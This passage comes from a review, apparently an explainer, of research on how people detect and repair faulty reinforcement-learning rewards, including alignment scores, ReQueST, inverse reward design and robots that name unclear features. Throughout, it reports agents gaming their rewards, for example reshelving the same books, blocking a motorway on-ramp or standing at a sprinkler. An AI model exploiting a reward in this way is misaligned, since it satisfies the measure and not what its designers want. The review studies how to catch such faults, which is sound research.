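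The researchers recommend trajectories that differ visibly in behaviour, and they tested how many a person needs to rank. They scored 54 rewards for Hungry Thirsty on 1,200 trajectories and again on small samples. With 12 trajectories, the ranking of the rewards had an average correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from the full set. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100. A dozen is a reasonable number to ask someone to rank, but the test covers one small task. It also measures agreement with a larger sample of the same kind of behaviour, so it does not test behaviour missing from both.

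For the user study, the researchers took 12 trajectories from partly trained agents, four each with low, medium and high numbers of fed steps. According to the paper's appendix, these agents had learned from the exact reward, so none had learned to exploit a faulty one, though a half-trained agent may well stay near the water by accident. All 12 runs had the same start and layout, which is necessary for the score to ignore potential-based shaping. Food and water were in neighbouring corners, which was the easy case in Booth and colleagues' experiment. A high score in this layout would not guarantee that a reward also works when they are farther apart.

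### Choosing between two rewards

The 2025 study had 11 participants, all self-described reinforcement learning practitioners. For each choice, they saw two rewards for Hungry Thirsty and picked the one that better matched a domain expert's ranking of the 12 trajectories, which they could also watch as videos. Each participant made four choices with each of three displays. The first showed only the two rewards. The second added each reward's alignment score. The third also had a plot with lines joining each trajectory's place in the expert's ranking to its place in the reward's ranking.

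The researchers trained agents on every reward beforehand and counted a choice as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at staying fed. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time with the rewards alone, 93% with the score and 95% with the score and the plot. Both improvements over the rewards alone were statistically significant, though each percentage is based on only about 44 choices. With the rewards alone, more than half of the participants did no better than chance, but three made no mistakes.

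The score also reduced participants' reported workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 7, or to 1.83 with the plot. Average completion time roughly halved with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the times exclude how long an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Eight of the 11 participants liked the display with the plot best. One of them explained that it showed which trajectories were out of order and so what kind of behaviour the reward favoured. Two participants liked the score without the plot least because it gave too little detail.

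The main weakness is that no expert ranked the trajectories. The researchers ordered them by the number of fed steps as a stand-in for an expert's preferences, and used the same number to decide which choice was correct. The score therefore contained information about the right answer that a real expert might not have supplied, and a participant could do well by picking the reward with the higher score without understanding either reward. Real experts also make mistakes and change their minds when ranking. The researchers warn that the score will mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

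The study is indirectly relevant to gaming, because participants who chose correctly usually avoided a reward that invites it. In 11 of the 12 pairs used, the worse reward gave points for being hungry but not thirsty, the same fault as in P25's reward. Agents trained on these rewards were fed on one or two steps out of 200, as one would expect if they stayed at the water. Agents trained on the better rewards in the same pairs averaged about 30 to 52 fed steps, and the best possible policy achieves about 96.

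However, they may not have known it. The researchers didn't ask participants to find loopholes, explain the difference between the rewards or predict what an agent would do. One reward in each pair was always better, so participants couldn't reject both and the researchers couldn't count false alarms. The study shows that the score helps people choose the less faulty of two rewards when the ranking behind the score is accurate.

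### Tuning eight weights for a lander

Designers usually have to write a reward, which is harder than choosing between two finished ones. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the score on writing a reward, with another 11 practitioners. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight terms, and participants had to choose the weights. The terms include changes in distance to the pad, speed and tilt, as well as engine use, crashing and landing safely.

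This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better one in each, without seeing any rewards or measurements. Participants could review 15 of the pairs. They entered weights, saw the return of each clip under those weights, and tried again until they were satisfied. Six of the eleven participants also saw the alignment score. Everyone could compare the returns with the researcher's choices pair by pair, so the study tested what the score adds to that information.

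Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often they landed on the pad. The average success rate was 0.63 in the group with the score and 0.20 in the group without it. The table lists all 11 participants in order of their final reward's score, which the researchers calculated for both groups.

| Alignment score of final reward | Participant saw the score | Landing success | Rewards tried |
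|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 0.99 | 89 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 1.00 | 80 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.60 | 19 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 0.17 | 55 |
| 0.68 | No | 0.00 | 8 |
| 0.64 | No | 0.99 | 86 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.61 | No | 0.00 | 21 |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0.00 | 16 |
| 0.41 | No | 0.00 | 54 |
| 0.24 | No | 0.00 | 79 |

The control group's average of 0.20 comes from one person whose agents almost always landed and four whose agents never did. With groups this small, one or two people can change the result. The standard errors are 0.18 and 0.20, so the difference of 0.43 between the groups is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The reported p-value of 0.042 is from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that the score helps. A two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for lower workload is somewhat stronger. Participants with the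 score averaged 2.81 on the seven-point scale and those without it 4.07, a difference that would remain significant in a two-sided test.

The alignment score can expose weights that reward the wrong behaviour. In Lunar Lander, a negative weight on the distance term rewards the craft for getting closer to the pad. One participant in the control group gave this term a positive weight, which rewards flying away, and another gave 20 points for crashing. Neither participant saw the scores for their rewards, which were 0.41 and 0.24, the two lowest in the study.

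A participant in the other group also rewarded flying away from the pad and, despite seeing the score, submitted a reward that scored only 0.42. The score doesn't show which weight is at fault, and Muslimani and colleagues suggest a version that would examine each term separately.

Agents can also fail to land without gaming the reward. One participant who saw the score set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. That reward scored 0.73, but its agents reached the pad in only 17% of attempts. It gave agents no feedback during the descent, so they may have found it hard to learn from. Muslimani and colleagues measured landings on the pad and participants' reported workload, but did not check whether agents had exploited the rewards or whether participants could tell.

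### Tuning a reward to please the score

Anyone who adjusts a reward to raise its alignment score is optimising the score, which makes the score a proxy too. Participants who could see it tried 44 rewards on average, all scored against the same expert's choices. With eight weights to adjust, a person may find a combination that happens to suit those clips but does badly on behaviour they don't contain.

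Muslimani and colleagues also built a program that maximises the score, which gives some evidence of what happens when the score becomes the target. The ordinary score is based on whether each pair is right or wrong, so a small change in the weights usually doesn't affect it. The program uses a smooth curve instead, so it can calculate how to adjust each weight to raise the score. Using the 148 comparisons, it produced ten rewards for Lunar Lander that scored between 0.81 and 0.88. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time. The simulator's standard reward scored 0.62 on the expert's preferences, but agents trained on it landed every time.

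Overfitting is one possible explanation. Another is that the expert also compared pairs of failures, and preferred a quick crash to a craft that hovered, burned fuel and then crashed. A reward can rank crashes differently from the expert and still train an agent to land. In that case neither the score nor the landing rate is wrong, because they measure different things. The standard reward may also be easier to learn from, which the score doesn't measure.

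The score also did not match the resulting behaviour in Gran Turismo 7, a racing game in which the same program learned one or two weights and left the others fixed. In an experiment aimed at fast driving, a reward trained with the program scored 0.97 and one trained with a more common method scored 0.965, but average lap times were 271 and 278 seconds. With the second reward, 11 of 552 cars failed to finish a lap in the time allowed, compared with about one with the first. In another experiment, aimed at timid driving, the learned rewards scored about −0.27, meaning that they ordered more pairs against the expert's preferences than with them. Agents trained on these rewards were still clearly more timid than agents trained on the default reward, with 1.3 attempts to overtake per race instead of 2.7 and 1.0 collisions instead of 4.4.

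A user can therefore raise the score without improving the behaviour, and a low score doesn't rule out the behaviour she wants. In the lander study, the rewards with low scores had obvious errors. But for scores between about 0.6 and 0.75, the agents' successful landing rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The score is more useful for rejecting a bad reward than for choosing between two decent ones.

A designer could guard against overfitting by setting aside some comparisons while tuning and calculating the score on them at the end. A large drop would show that the weights suit only the comparisons she tuned against. This would not reveal a loophole, because the clips she set aside come from the same collection and predate the new reward. To find one, she would have to train an agent on the reward, ask the expert to rank some of its runs alongside the old clips, and calculate the score again. If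 the agent has found something like the reshelving trick, its run will have the highest return, but the expert will rank it last.

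## Testing a reward on invented behaviour and new settings

The alignment score can reveal a loophole only if at least one of the ranked trajectories exploits it. Since 2017, researchers have written programs that look for cases where a reward goes wrong and show them to a person. Some programs invent behaviour for the person to judge. Others propose a setting, such as a road with the other cars in awkward places, and show how the system would behave there under the current reward.

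### Four kinds of invented behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presented ReQueST, a method for tasks that have no written reward function. A person labels examples of behaviour, most of them invented, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict the labels.

To invent them, the program needs a model of how the environment works, which it usually learns from recordings of random actions. It can then compose trajectories without running the real system, which is an advantage if a trajectory ends in a crash. It searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

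J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how useful a label for the trajectory would be and p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the model of the environment. The number λ sets the weight on realism. With λ at zero, the program can compose physically impossible trajectories. In a car-racing game these were hard to interpret, so the researchers made the program follow the model there.

In each round, the program composes one trajectory for each of four versions of J.

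| Behaviour the program looks for | Purpose | Example from the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model is least sure how to label it | To get labels that will change the model's predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| It has the highest predicted reward | To expose bad behaviour that the model rates as good | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| It has the lowest predicted reward | To add unsafe behaviour, which is rare in ordinary recordings | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
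| It differs most from everything labelled so far | To cover behaviour missing from the data | The car stays still |

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Each label has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward is the average of these rewards, weighted by the probability the model gives each label. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0 and −10, and the model gives a step an 80% chance of being good, 15% of being neutral and 5% of being unsafe. The predicted reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.3.

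The reward model consists of several networks that start from different random weights. After each round, they are all retrained on every label so far, and the program treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. The person can stop when the behaviour with the highest predicted reward looks good, the behaviour with the lowest looks bad, and the cases where the networks disagree seem ambiguous to her too. An agent is trained on the reward only after she stops.

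### A reward model that overshot the goal

Reddy and colleagues tested whether this catches gaming in a simple navigation task. A point moves around a square map with a goal region and, towards the upper right, a trap. During training, the point starts in the lower left corner and rarely meets the trap. In the final test, it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap.

The reward model began with a few demonstrations, in which the steps near the start were neutral and the steps in the goal, further up and to the right, were good. It extrapolated that moving past the goal in the same direction was also good, which an agent could have exploited. The first invented examples with a high predicted reward were in the upper right corner and were labelled "neutral". After a few more rounds, the examples with a high predicted reward clustered inside the goal.

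The researchers measured the false positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classed as good. With ReQueST, the rate fell until these mistakes were rare. Two comparison methods, which collected feedback only on behaviour recorded from the starting position used in training, produced reward models that still rewarded going past the goal. In the final test, their agents failed 75% of the time, while the ReQueST agent never entered the trap.

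A program labelled the examples using the positions of the goal and the trap, and no people took part. The experiment therefore shows that correct labels on these examples repair the reward model, but not that people would label them correctly. The examples were also easy to label, because each invented "trajectory" was a single jump from the start to some point on the map.

The comparison also favoured ReQueST because the starting state used in training kept the other methods away from the trap. When Reddy and colleagues tested the agents from that starting state, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. They also left out each of the four kinds of example in turn. In the navigation task, the reward model's accuracy fell only when they left out the uncertain examples, not when they left out those with the highest predicted reward, which are meant to expose gaming.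 The four kinds together reduced false positives, but the experiment doesn't show that the kind meant to expose gaming was responsible.

### A written reward as evidence

ReQueST starts without a written reward. A designer who writes one usually has particular settings in mind, and the reward may mean little in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended goal and interpret it based on the settings the designer had in mind.

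Their rewards are weighted sums of features. Let w be a list of weights that might express the intended goal, and P(w) its probability before the robot sees the written reward. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that the robot would collect in the designer's settings by following the written reward. Then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so a candidate w gains probability only if the reward she chose serves w better than the alternatives would.

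Suppose a robot has two sensors for recognising its destination. Each sensor has a feature, which is 1 if the robot stops on a square that the sensor identifies as the destination and 0 if not. The sensors agreed on every map the designer tried, so stopping at the destination gave (1, 1). She wrote the weights (1, 0), which use only the first sensor. For simplicity, suppose her only alternative was a reward that would have kept the robot away from the destination, giving (0, 0), and let β be 5.

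If the intended weights are (1, 0) or (0, 1), the probability of her writing the reward she did is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 1), or 0.993, because w · φ̃ equals 1 in both cases. If the intended weights are (−1, 0), meaning that she wants the robot to stay away, the probability is 0.007. If all three candidates start out equally likely, their probabilities become 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.3%. The robot can infer that she wants it to reach the destination, but not which sensor to trust if they disagree.

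On a new map, a nearby square of lava gives the same reading as the destination on the first sensor only, so its features are (1, 0). The real destination is further away, but both squares score 1 under the written reward, so a robot that follows it literally goes to the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of likely weights and choose the plan whose worst score in the sample was highest. The lava scores 1 under one of the two likely sets of weights and 0 under the other, while the destination scores 1 under both, so the robot goes to the destination.

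In the paper's simulations on maps like these, robots that planned this way drove onto lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method did less well when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier trained without examples of lava. The designer was simulated, and the researchers left studies with people for future work. They also note that such a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that robots would need to ask the designer further questions.

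### Choosing the next setting to show the designer

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) turned that suggestion into a procedure. The designer writes a reward that works in the settings she has seen so far. A program uses the formula above to work out which intended goals are still plausible, then proposes a new setting. The designer watches the behaviour her reward produces there and revises the reward.

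The program picks the setting in which the designer's answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. In the sensor example, the two likely candidates leave about one bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss. Another map on which the sensors agree would not reduce that uncertainty. On a map where they disagree, the designer would have to write a reward that favours one of the two squares, which could remove nearly all the uncertainty. The current reward is also likely to fail in these settings, although the program does not look for failures directly. A tool like this might have shown Booth and colleagues' participants the layouts in which their rewards stopped working.

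He and Dragan tried the procedure on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six weights, for outcomes such as speed and distance from other cars. The cars and cones could be arranged in about 274,000 ways, far too many for a designer to inspect. In each round, the program compared 64 of these arrangements, which took about four minutes.

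The first tests used simulated designers whose true reward was known. Settings chosen by the program led to better rewards than settings chosen at random or settings chosen as difficult because cars and cones were close by. Some useful settings looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where the current reward made the car crash.

In the second experiment, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution revised rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing settings. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted how often the resulting cars broke any of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road, in settings kept for testing. The cars broke the fewest rules on average when the program had chosen the settings.

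The experts also watched the car drive with their own rewards in each proposed setting and rated its behaviour. They rated it worse in the program's settings than in the difficult ones. In several of the worst-rated cases, the car broke none of the seven rules but narrowly missed another vehicle. A designer who relied on an automatic count of violations would have passed these cases.

This comes close to testing whether people can catch gaming, because the experts saw a car drive in a way they disliked while scoring well on a reward they had written. The program found revealing settings, and experts who revised their rewards in those settings ended up with fewer violations. But He and Dragan did not count how many bad cases the experts missed or how many acceptable ones they marked down.

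### Repairing a reward by comparison with a second policy

The methods so far look for a reward's faults without training an agent on it. Preference-Based Reward Repair, which Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) introduced in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trains a policy on the written reward and tests the reward by what the policy learns to do. A person compares the policy's runs with those of a reference policy and picks the better run in each pair. The reference policy can be a simple heuristic or an older system and need not be very good. The program learns a correction from these choices, adds it to the written reward and trains the policy again.

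The library robot shows how this can locate a fault. Under its first reward, the trained policy reshelves the same three books for a return of 20. Suppose the reference policy slowly shelves eight different books for a return of 8, and the librarian prefers the reference run. The correction has to reverse the order of the two returns, which it could do by raising the 8 or lowering the 20.

The method favours lowering the 20. In training, the program minimises the sum of three terms:

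- the error in predicting the person's choices from the corrected reward
- a penalty for any correction to runs in pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly
- a penalty for any correction to the preferred run in pairs that it ranked wrongly.

The last penalty discourages changing the total for the reference run. Lowering the reward for placing a book would change that total, since the reference run contains eight placements. The librarian's earlier repair, a penalty for taking books off the shelf, would leave it unchanged and lower the reshelving run's total to 3. The librarian never has to say which step was wrong. The method tends to lower rewards that are too high, but both penalties fade over successive rounds, so the program can still raise a reward that was too low.

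Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks from Pan and others' work on reward hacking. In the traffic task, the written reward is average speed, and the self-driving cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp so nobody can merge. In a small grid world, an agent that should water tomatoes instead stands at a sprinkler that makes them look watered. The other two tasks are setting lockdown rules in a pandemic and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes.

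In all four tasks, the repaired rewards produced policies that did better than the reference policy on the true reward, an independent measure of the goal. They also matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch. In every task except traffic, the method beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. These gains were averaged over three training runs. But when the researchers trained an insulin policy on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, its true return eventually fell. The policy may have been exploiting a fault that the comparisons had not revealed.

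The paper also proves that, once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. The repaired reward is then unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only for those two policies, so it may still rank a third wrongly. The proof also assumes error-free judgements, whereas the experiments used noisy ones.

Those judgements all came from a program that knew the true reward. The researchers say that collecting enough of them from experts would have cost too much. A person would have needed to compare whole runs, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin task, and notice what was wrong with one of them. After the repair, a user could still read the original reward, but she could only test the correction, because it is a neural network.

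### Browsing many behaviours at once

In the methods above, a program decides what the person sees, but a team based mainly at Aalto University in Finland has built two displays that let users choose for themselves. The earlier one, from Shi, Zhu and colleagues' *Interactive Reward Tuning* (2024), is for setting the weights in a reward. The program first trains a policy that can act on any set of weights, then generates behaviour for many sets. Each behaviour appears as a point on a map, with similar behaviours close together. A user who selects a cluster sees sample videos, charts of the movements and the range of weights that produced those behaviours.

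The researchers demonstrate the display with a simulated walker that should do the splits. Its reward has four terms: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The largest cluster contains walkers that keep their bodies straight and fall over, and the display shows that their weights favour the two straightness terms. A second cluster contains real attempts at the splits, but some end with the torso on the ground. The user filters those out by torso height and settles on weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. This example makes it plausible that users could spot reward gaming, because they see the weights next to the behaviour they lead to.

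The evaluation did not test this. Simulated users searched for a target among 200 random points on a plane, with no robot, video or reward weights. With about 15 queries, they got closer to the target by choosing between clusters than by comparing pairs of points. The scores were 0.954 against 0.929 under one model of user error and 0.972 against 0.904 under another. Shi and colleagues therefore measured how efficiently an idealised user can search, and assumed that similar behaviours appear close together.

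The later display is a dashboard from *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025). As in ReQueST, the reward is a network that learns from people's preferences. People usually give these preferences by comparing two videos at a time. The dashboard instead arranges up to about 200 behaviours in a circular chart, grouped by similarity, and the user picks two groups and marks the better one. Lines across the chart show which comparisons she has made and which the program suggests.

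If people only say that standing is better than lying down, a robot that should walk will learn to stand still. Users also need to compare less obvious pairs, such as crawling forwards and lying still, and they are more likely to do so if an overview shows them the whole range of behaviour.

*Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news item from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), reports that the simulated robots performed "up to 60% better". The figure comes from a test in which ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a one-legged robot to move to the right. Each spent 21 minutes giving feedback with the dashboard and 21 minutes comparing pairs. The robot's average true reward was 1,043 with the dashboard and 648 with pairs, a difference of about 61%. This is a difference between averages, although "up to" suggests a maximum.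 The dashboard gave the better result for seven of the ten people, and its best result was over 2,500. Without that result, the dashboard average would be at most 881. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and FCAI also mentions the small number of participants.

Participants gave 86.7% more preferences with the dashboard, and 10.8% of them were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. They rated the dashboard as more efficient but harder to use. A larger improvement in the paper, 69.34%, comes from simulated users on six tasks. When the researchers held the number of preferences equal, the advantage over pairs in simulation was no longer statistically significant, so part of the benefit probably comes from collecting more feedback in the same time.

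The true reward is independent of the learned one, so the 61% is a difference in how well the robot did the task. But nobody asked the participants to find behaviour that the learned reward rated too highly. The dashboard would have made that difficult, because Kompatscher and colleagues hid the predicted rewards to avoid influencing people's preferences. A user therefore can't pick out the behaviour with the highest predicted reward and check whether she agrees. The dashboard could show her the predictions after she has given her preferences for each round.

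## A robot that says which part of its goal is unclear

Kompatscher and colleagues' dashboard suggests behaviours to compare, but it doesn't explain what is still unclear about the reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot name the unclear part in plain language, for example "distance to the laptop", and ask for demonstrations that would clarify it. They call this ambiguity-sensitive querying.

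### Neglect and indifference look the same

In their example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot later keeps the cup upright but moves uncomfortably close to the laptop. The demonstrations could mean that she doesn't mind how close it gets, or that she had too much else to attend to while teaching.

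The robot's reward is a weighted sum of four features: distance from the laptop, distance from a person, closeness to the table and how upright the cup is. Methods that learn a reward from demonstrations usually assume that people take equal care over every feature. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature its own attention weight, so the probability that a person demonstrates trajectory τ is

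P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + β₄θ₄φ₄(τ)).

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total for feature i over the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently she attended to it while demonstrating.

The formula contains only the product of β and θ. If the person cares about the laptop (θ = 1) but paid it no attention (β = 0), the product is 0. If she paid close attention (β = 5) but doesn't care about it (θ = 0), the product is also 0. The formula predicts the same demonstrations in both cases, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help the robot tell them apart.

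### Looking for features that vary too much

The robot can still work out which features to ask about by calculating the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. A person who is trying to keep the arm away from the laptop will produce similar distances each time, while the distances will vary widely if she isn't.

Suppose that the arm's average distance from the laptop in five demonstrations is 12, 35, 20, 48 and 25 cm. The variance is about 195. To give the program something to compare this with, Merker and colleagues built reference distributions from simulated demonstrators, some of whom paid attention to the feature and some of whom ignored it. If a variance of 195 is nine times as likely among those who ignored the laptop, and both cases were equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that the person ignored it. The program does this calculation for each of the 16 possible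 sets of neglected features and picks the most probable one.

Some features vary because they don't matter, and asking about them would waste the person's time. Before the comparison, the program can therefore use a language model, GPT-5.2, to predict which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task and remove the rest, such as the distance to a fork. But the prompt includes an instruction to reject any feature whose importance is unclear, so the robot may never ask about an unusual preference.

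Once the program has picked a feature, the robot asks for demonstrations that focus on it. If the person cares about the laptop, she will now keep the arm away from it consistently. If she doesn't, the distances should still vary even though she is thinking about them. The program learns one set of preferences from both groups of demonstrations but gives each group different attention weights. It assumes low attention to the laptop and high attention to everything else in the original group, and the reverse in the new one.

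Variance can't reveal every gap. If the laptop was always at the far edge of the table, its distance from the arm may hardly have changed, and the program could mistake this for careful control. It could make the same error if the person consistently made a mistake, such as always passing 5 cm from the laptop. The robot also can't ask about anything missing from its list of features, which is the kind of gap that Knox and colleagues' fifth check is meant to find.

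In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations and then up to five more on the features it had asked about. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest. When one feature was unclear, the method did better than asking about features at random and nearly as well as always asking about the right one. However, the simulated demonstrators followed the same model as those used for the reference distributions, either attending to a feature or ignoring it completely. Real people's attention is less clear-cut, so the detection step may work less well with them.

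### Twelve people and a robot arm

The user study tested the request for help on a real arm. Twelve people, most with some experience of robots, taught it to carry a mug by guiding it with their hands. Each of them responded to three kinds of request:

- **Unguided:** the robot asked for a demonstration without giving any other information.
- **Rollout:** the robot first carried the mug as its current reward dictated, then asked for a demonstration.
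- **Explanation:** the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked for a demonstration focused on it.

For each kind of request, participants gave three demonstrations in a task where the unclear feature was distance from a person and three in a task where it was distance from the laptop. Merker and colleagues added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and learned a reward from the combined set. They then measured the change in the true reward of the trajectories selected using the learned reward, relative to the range of possible true rewards. The true reward weighted all four features equally.

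| Request | Change in true reward (standard error) | Workload | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 (0.005) | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 (0.005) | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 (0.005) | 25.6 | 5 |

Explanations led to significantly better rewards than either alternative (p < 0.001 for both), although the gain was only about 2% of the range. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

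Most of the gain from explanations came from how the program used the demonstrations that followed, rather than from people giving better ones. The program applied the separate attention weights only after an explanation. Without those weights, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the true reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When Merker and colleagues applied the weights to all three kinds of request, the differences between the requests were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The explanation was still useful, because it gave the program grounds to assume what the person was focusing on and so to apply the weights.

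Participants' accounts of what they had emphasised are more direct evidence of whether people can find a fault. After an explanation, they overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, but after a rollout they often picked the wrong one, even though they had just watched the robot act on its faulty reward. One run may not show clearly which feature is at fault. Some participants still liked having a concrete path to correct, so a robot could reasonably show its path and also name the feature.

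A short phrase can also be ambiguous. When the robot was uncertain about the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved the arm as far away as they could. The spread in participants' average distances was more than twice as large as with unguided requests, but the overall average hardly changed (0.380 compared with 0.378). Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

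The researchers told participants all four objectives at the start and repeated them before each kind of request. This kept the intended goal the same for everyone, but it also meant that no participant was supposed to be indifferent to the laptop. The study therefore didn't test the original problem, which was whether the robot can distinguish indifference from neglect. Outside the laboratory, a person who doesn't care about the laptop might take the robot's question as a hint that she should. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters and only then request demonstrations.

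Second, the explanation always named the right feature, so the study measured how well the program recovered the reward only when the robot's diagnosis was correct. Nobody had to judge whether the diagnosis was right.

### If the robot names the wrong feature

Suppose the laptop is the unclear feature, but the robot asks about distance from people. The person then gives new demonstrations in which she carefully keeps away from people. The robot assumes that she was paying attention to the laptop in her original demonstrations, and because her distance from it varied widely in those, it concludes that she doesn't care about the laptop. It learns almost nothing about the laptop from the new demonstrations because it assumes that she was ignoring the laptop in them. The fault therefore remains, and the robot has no reason to ask about the laptop.

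If the robot asks about the wrong feature, a person who follows its request may make the problem worse. In the task where the robot correctly asked about distance from people, participants' average distances from the laptop were 3.4 times as spread out as with unguided requests. Merker and colleagues think that participants paid less attention to features the robot hadn't mentioned. That is reasonable when the robot has identified the right feature, but when it hasn't, people will pay less attention to the one that needs correcting.

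The closest evidence comes from the simulation, where requests about random features generally led to slower improvement. But a simulated demonstrator can't be misled into believing the rest of the reward is sound, or object to the question. To test this with people, researchers would have to make the robot name the wrong feature in some trials and the right one in others, then count missed errors and false alarms.

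*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a user study with a similar coffee task, in which participants compare trajectories instead of demonstrating them. The study separately varies whether the program uses its knowledge of the unclear feature to choose the questions and whether participants get an explanation. This could show how much the explanation contributes, which is hard to tell from Merker and colleagues' results. None of the study's six hypotheses concerns a wrong explanation.

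### Knowing the weights and predicting the behaviour

People could catch a wrong diagnosis more easily if they understood the whole reward, so it matters which explanations give them that understanding. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests of it. The first two test whether participants know what is in the reward, by having them describe how the robot makes decisions, then pick the relevant features from a list and weight them. The other two test whether they know what behaviour the reward leads to, by having them choose which of several trajectories the robot would prefer, then demonstrate the behaviour it would rate highest.

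*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023), a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment with people in which a statistical analysis found two components in how well a person's reward matches a robot's: agreement on features and weights, and agreement on behaviour. The match can be better on one than on the other. The library robot's first rule, for example, is easier to understand than the reshelving is to predict.

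*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of ways to explain rewards. Rewards with more features were harder to understand and increased people's workload. Showing people the reward directly worked well whether it had few features or many, but giving them full or nearly full information also increased their workload. The best alternative was abstraction, which combines several features into one concept. It reduced workload when the reward was complex.

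An abstraction could hide the kind of fault that Merker and colleagues' robot asks about. If a display combined the distances from people and from the laptop into a single weight for "safety", the user couldn't see that the distance from the laptop had no weight. These experiments measured how well people understood a reward, but did not test whether they could correct a faulty one.

These explanations are easiest to give when the features have names. For a reward stored in a neural network, *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) generates pairs of short trajectories and shows the reward for each. If a car gets 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a user might infer that the reward discourages swerving. Knox and colleagues' test for loopholes relies on the same kind of comparison. In Wehner's experiment, a second model standing in for a person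 learned a substantial amount about the reward from these explanations, but not everything. The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations would help people understand or correct the reward.

### Trying out an admissions score

The clearest evidence that testing a score helps people understand it comes from a study of university admissions. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a model to sort applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Its score is also a weighted sum, of 15 attributes such as test results, though the model doesn't maximise a reward over time.

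Most of the 199 participants, who were recruited online, were not experts in algorithms. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four groups each saw a different display, which either showed or hid how the attributes added up to a decision. Two were static displays of 20 applicants, and the other two let participants change an applicant's details and see the new decision. Everyone then took a 12-question quiz, which included questions such as which change would most improve an applicant's chances.

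| Display | Average correct answers | Extra minutes compared with the list |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | – |
| Static, calculation hidden | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Static, calculation shown | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Interactive, calculation hidden | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Interactive, calculation shown | 7.5 | 7.1 |

Participants with an interactive display answered about two more questions correctly than those with a static one, while showing the calculation added about one. In this experiment, testing the score helped more than seeing how it worked. The extra time may explain some of the benefit. Cheng and colleagues write that all four displays improved understanding, but their regression shows no significant gain for the static display that hid the calculation.

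None of the displays changed participants' trust in the algorithm. Some participants objected to any algorithm making such decisions, however well they understood it. Unchanged trust doesn't necessarily mean the displays failed, because an explanation should lower trust in a bad algorithm and raise it in a good one. All participants saw the same algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether the displays helped them tell a good algorithm from a bad one.

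The study also can't show whether participants would have corrected the model better. They could change an applicant's details but not the weights, and nobody asked them to look for faults. Two of the researchers had labelled the training examples from their own experience of admissions, so the model was a proxy for good admissions decisions. But the quiz tested only whether participants could predict the model's output.

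### Choosing between kinds of error

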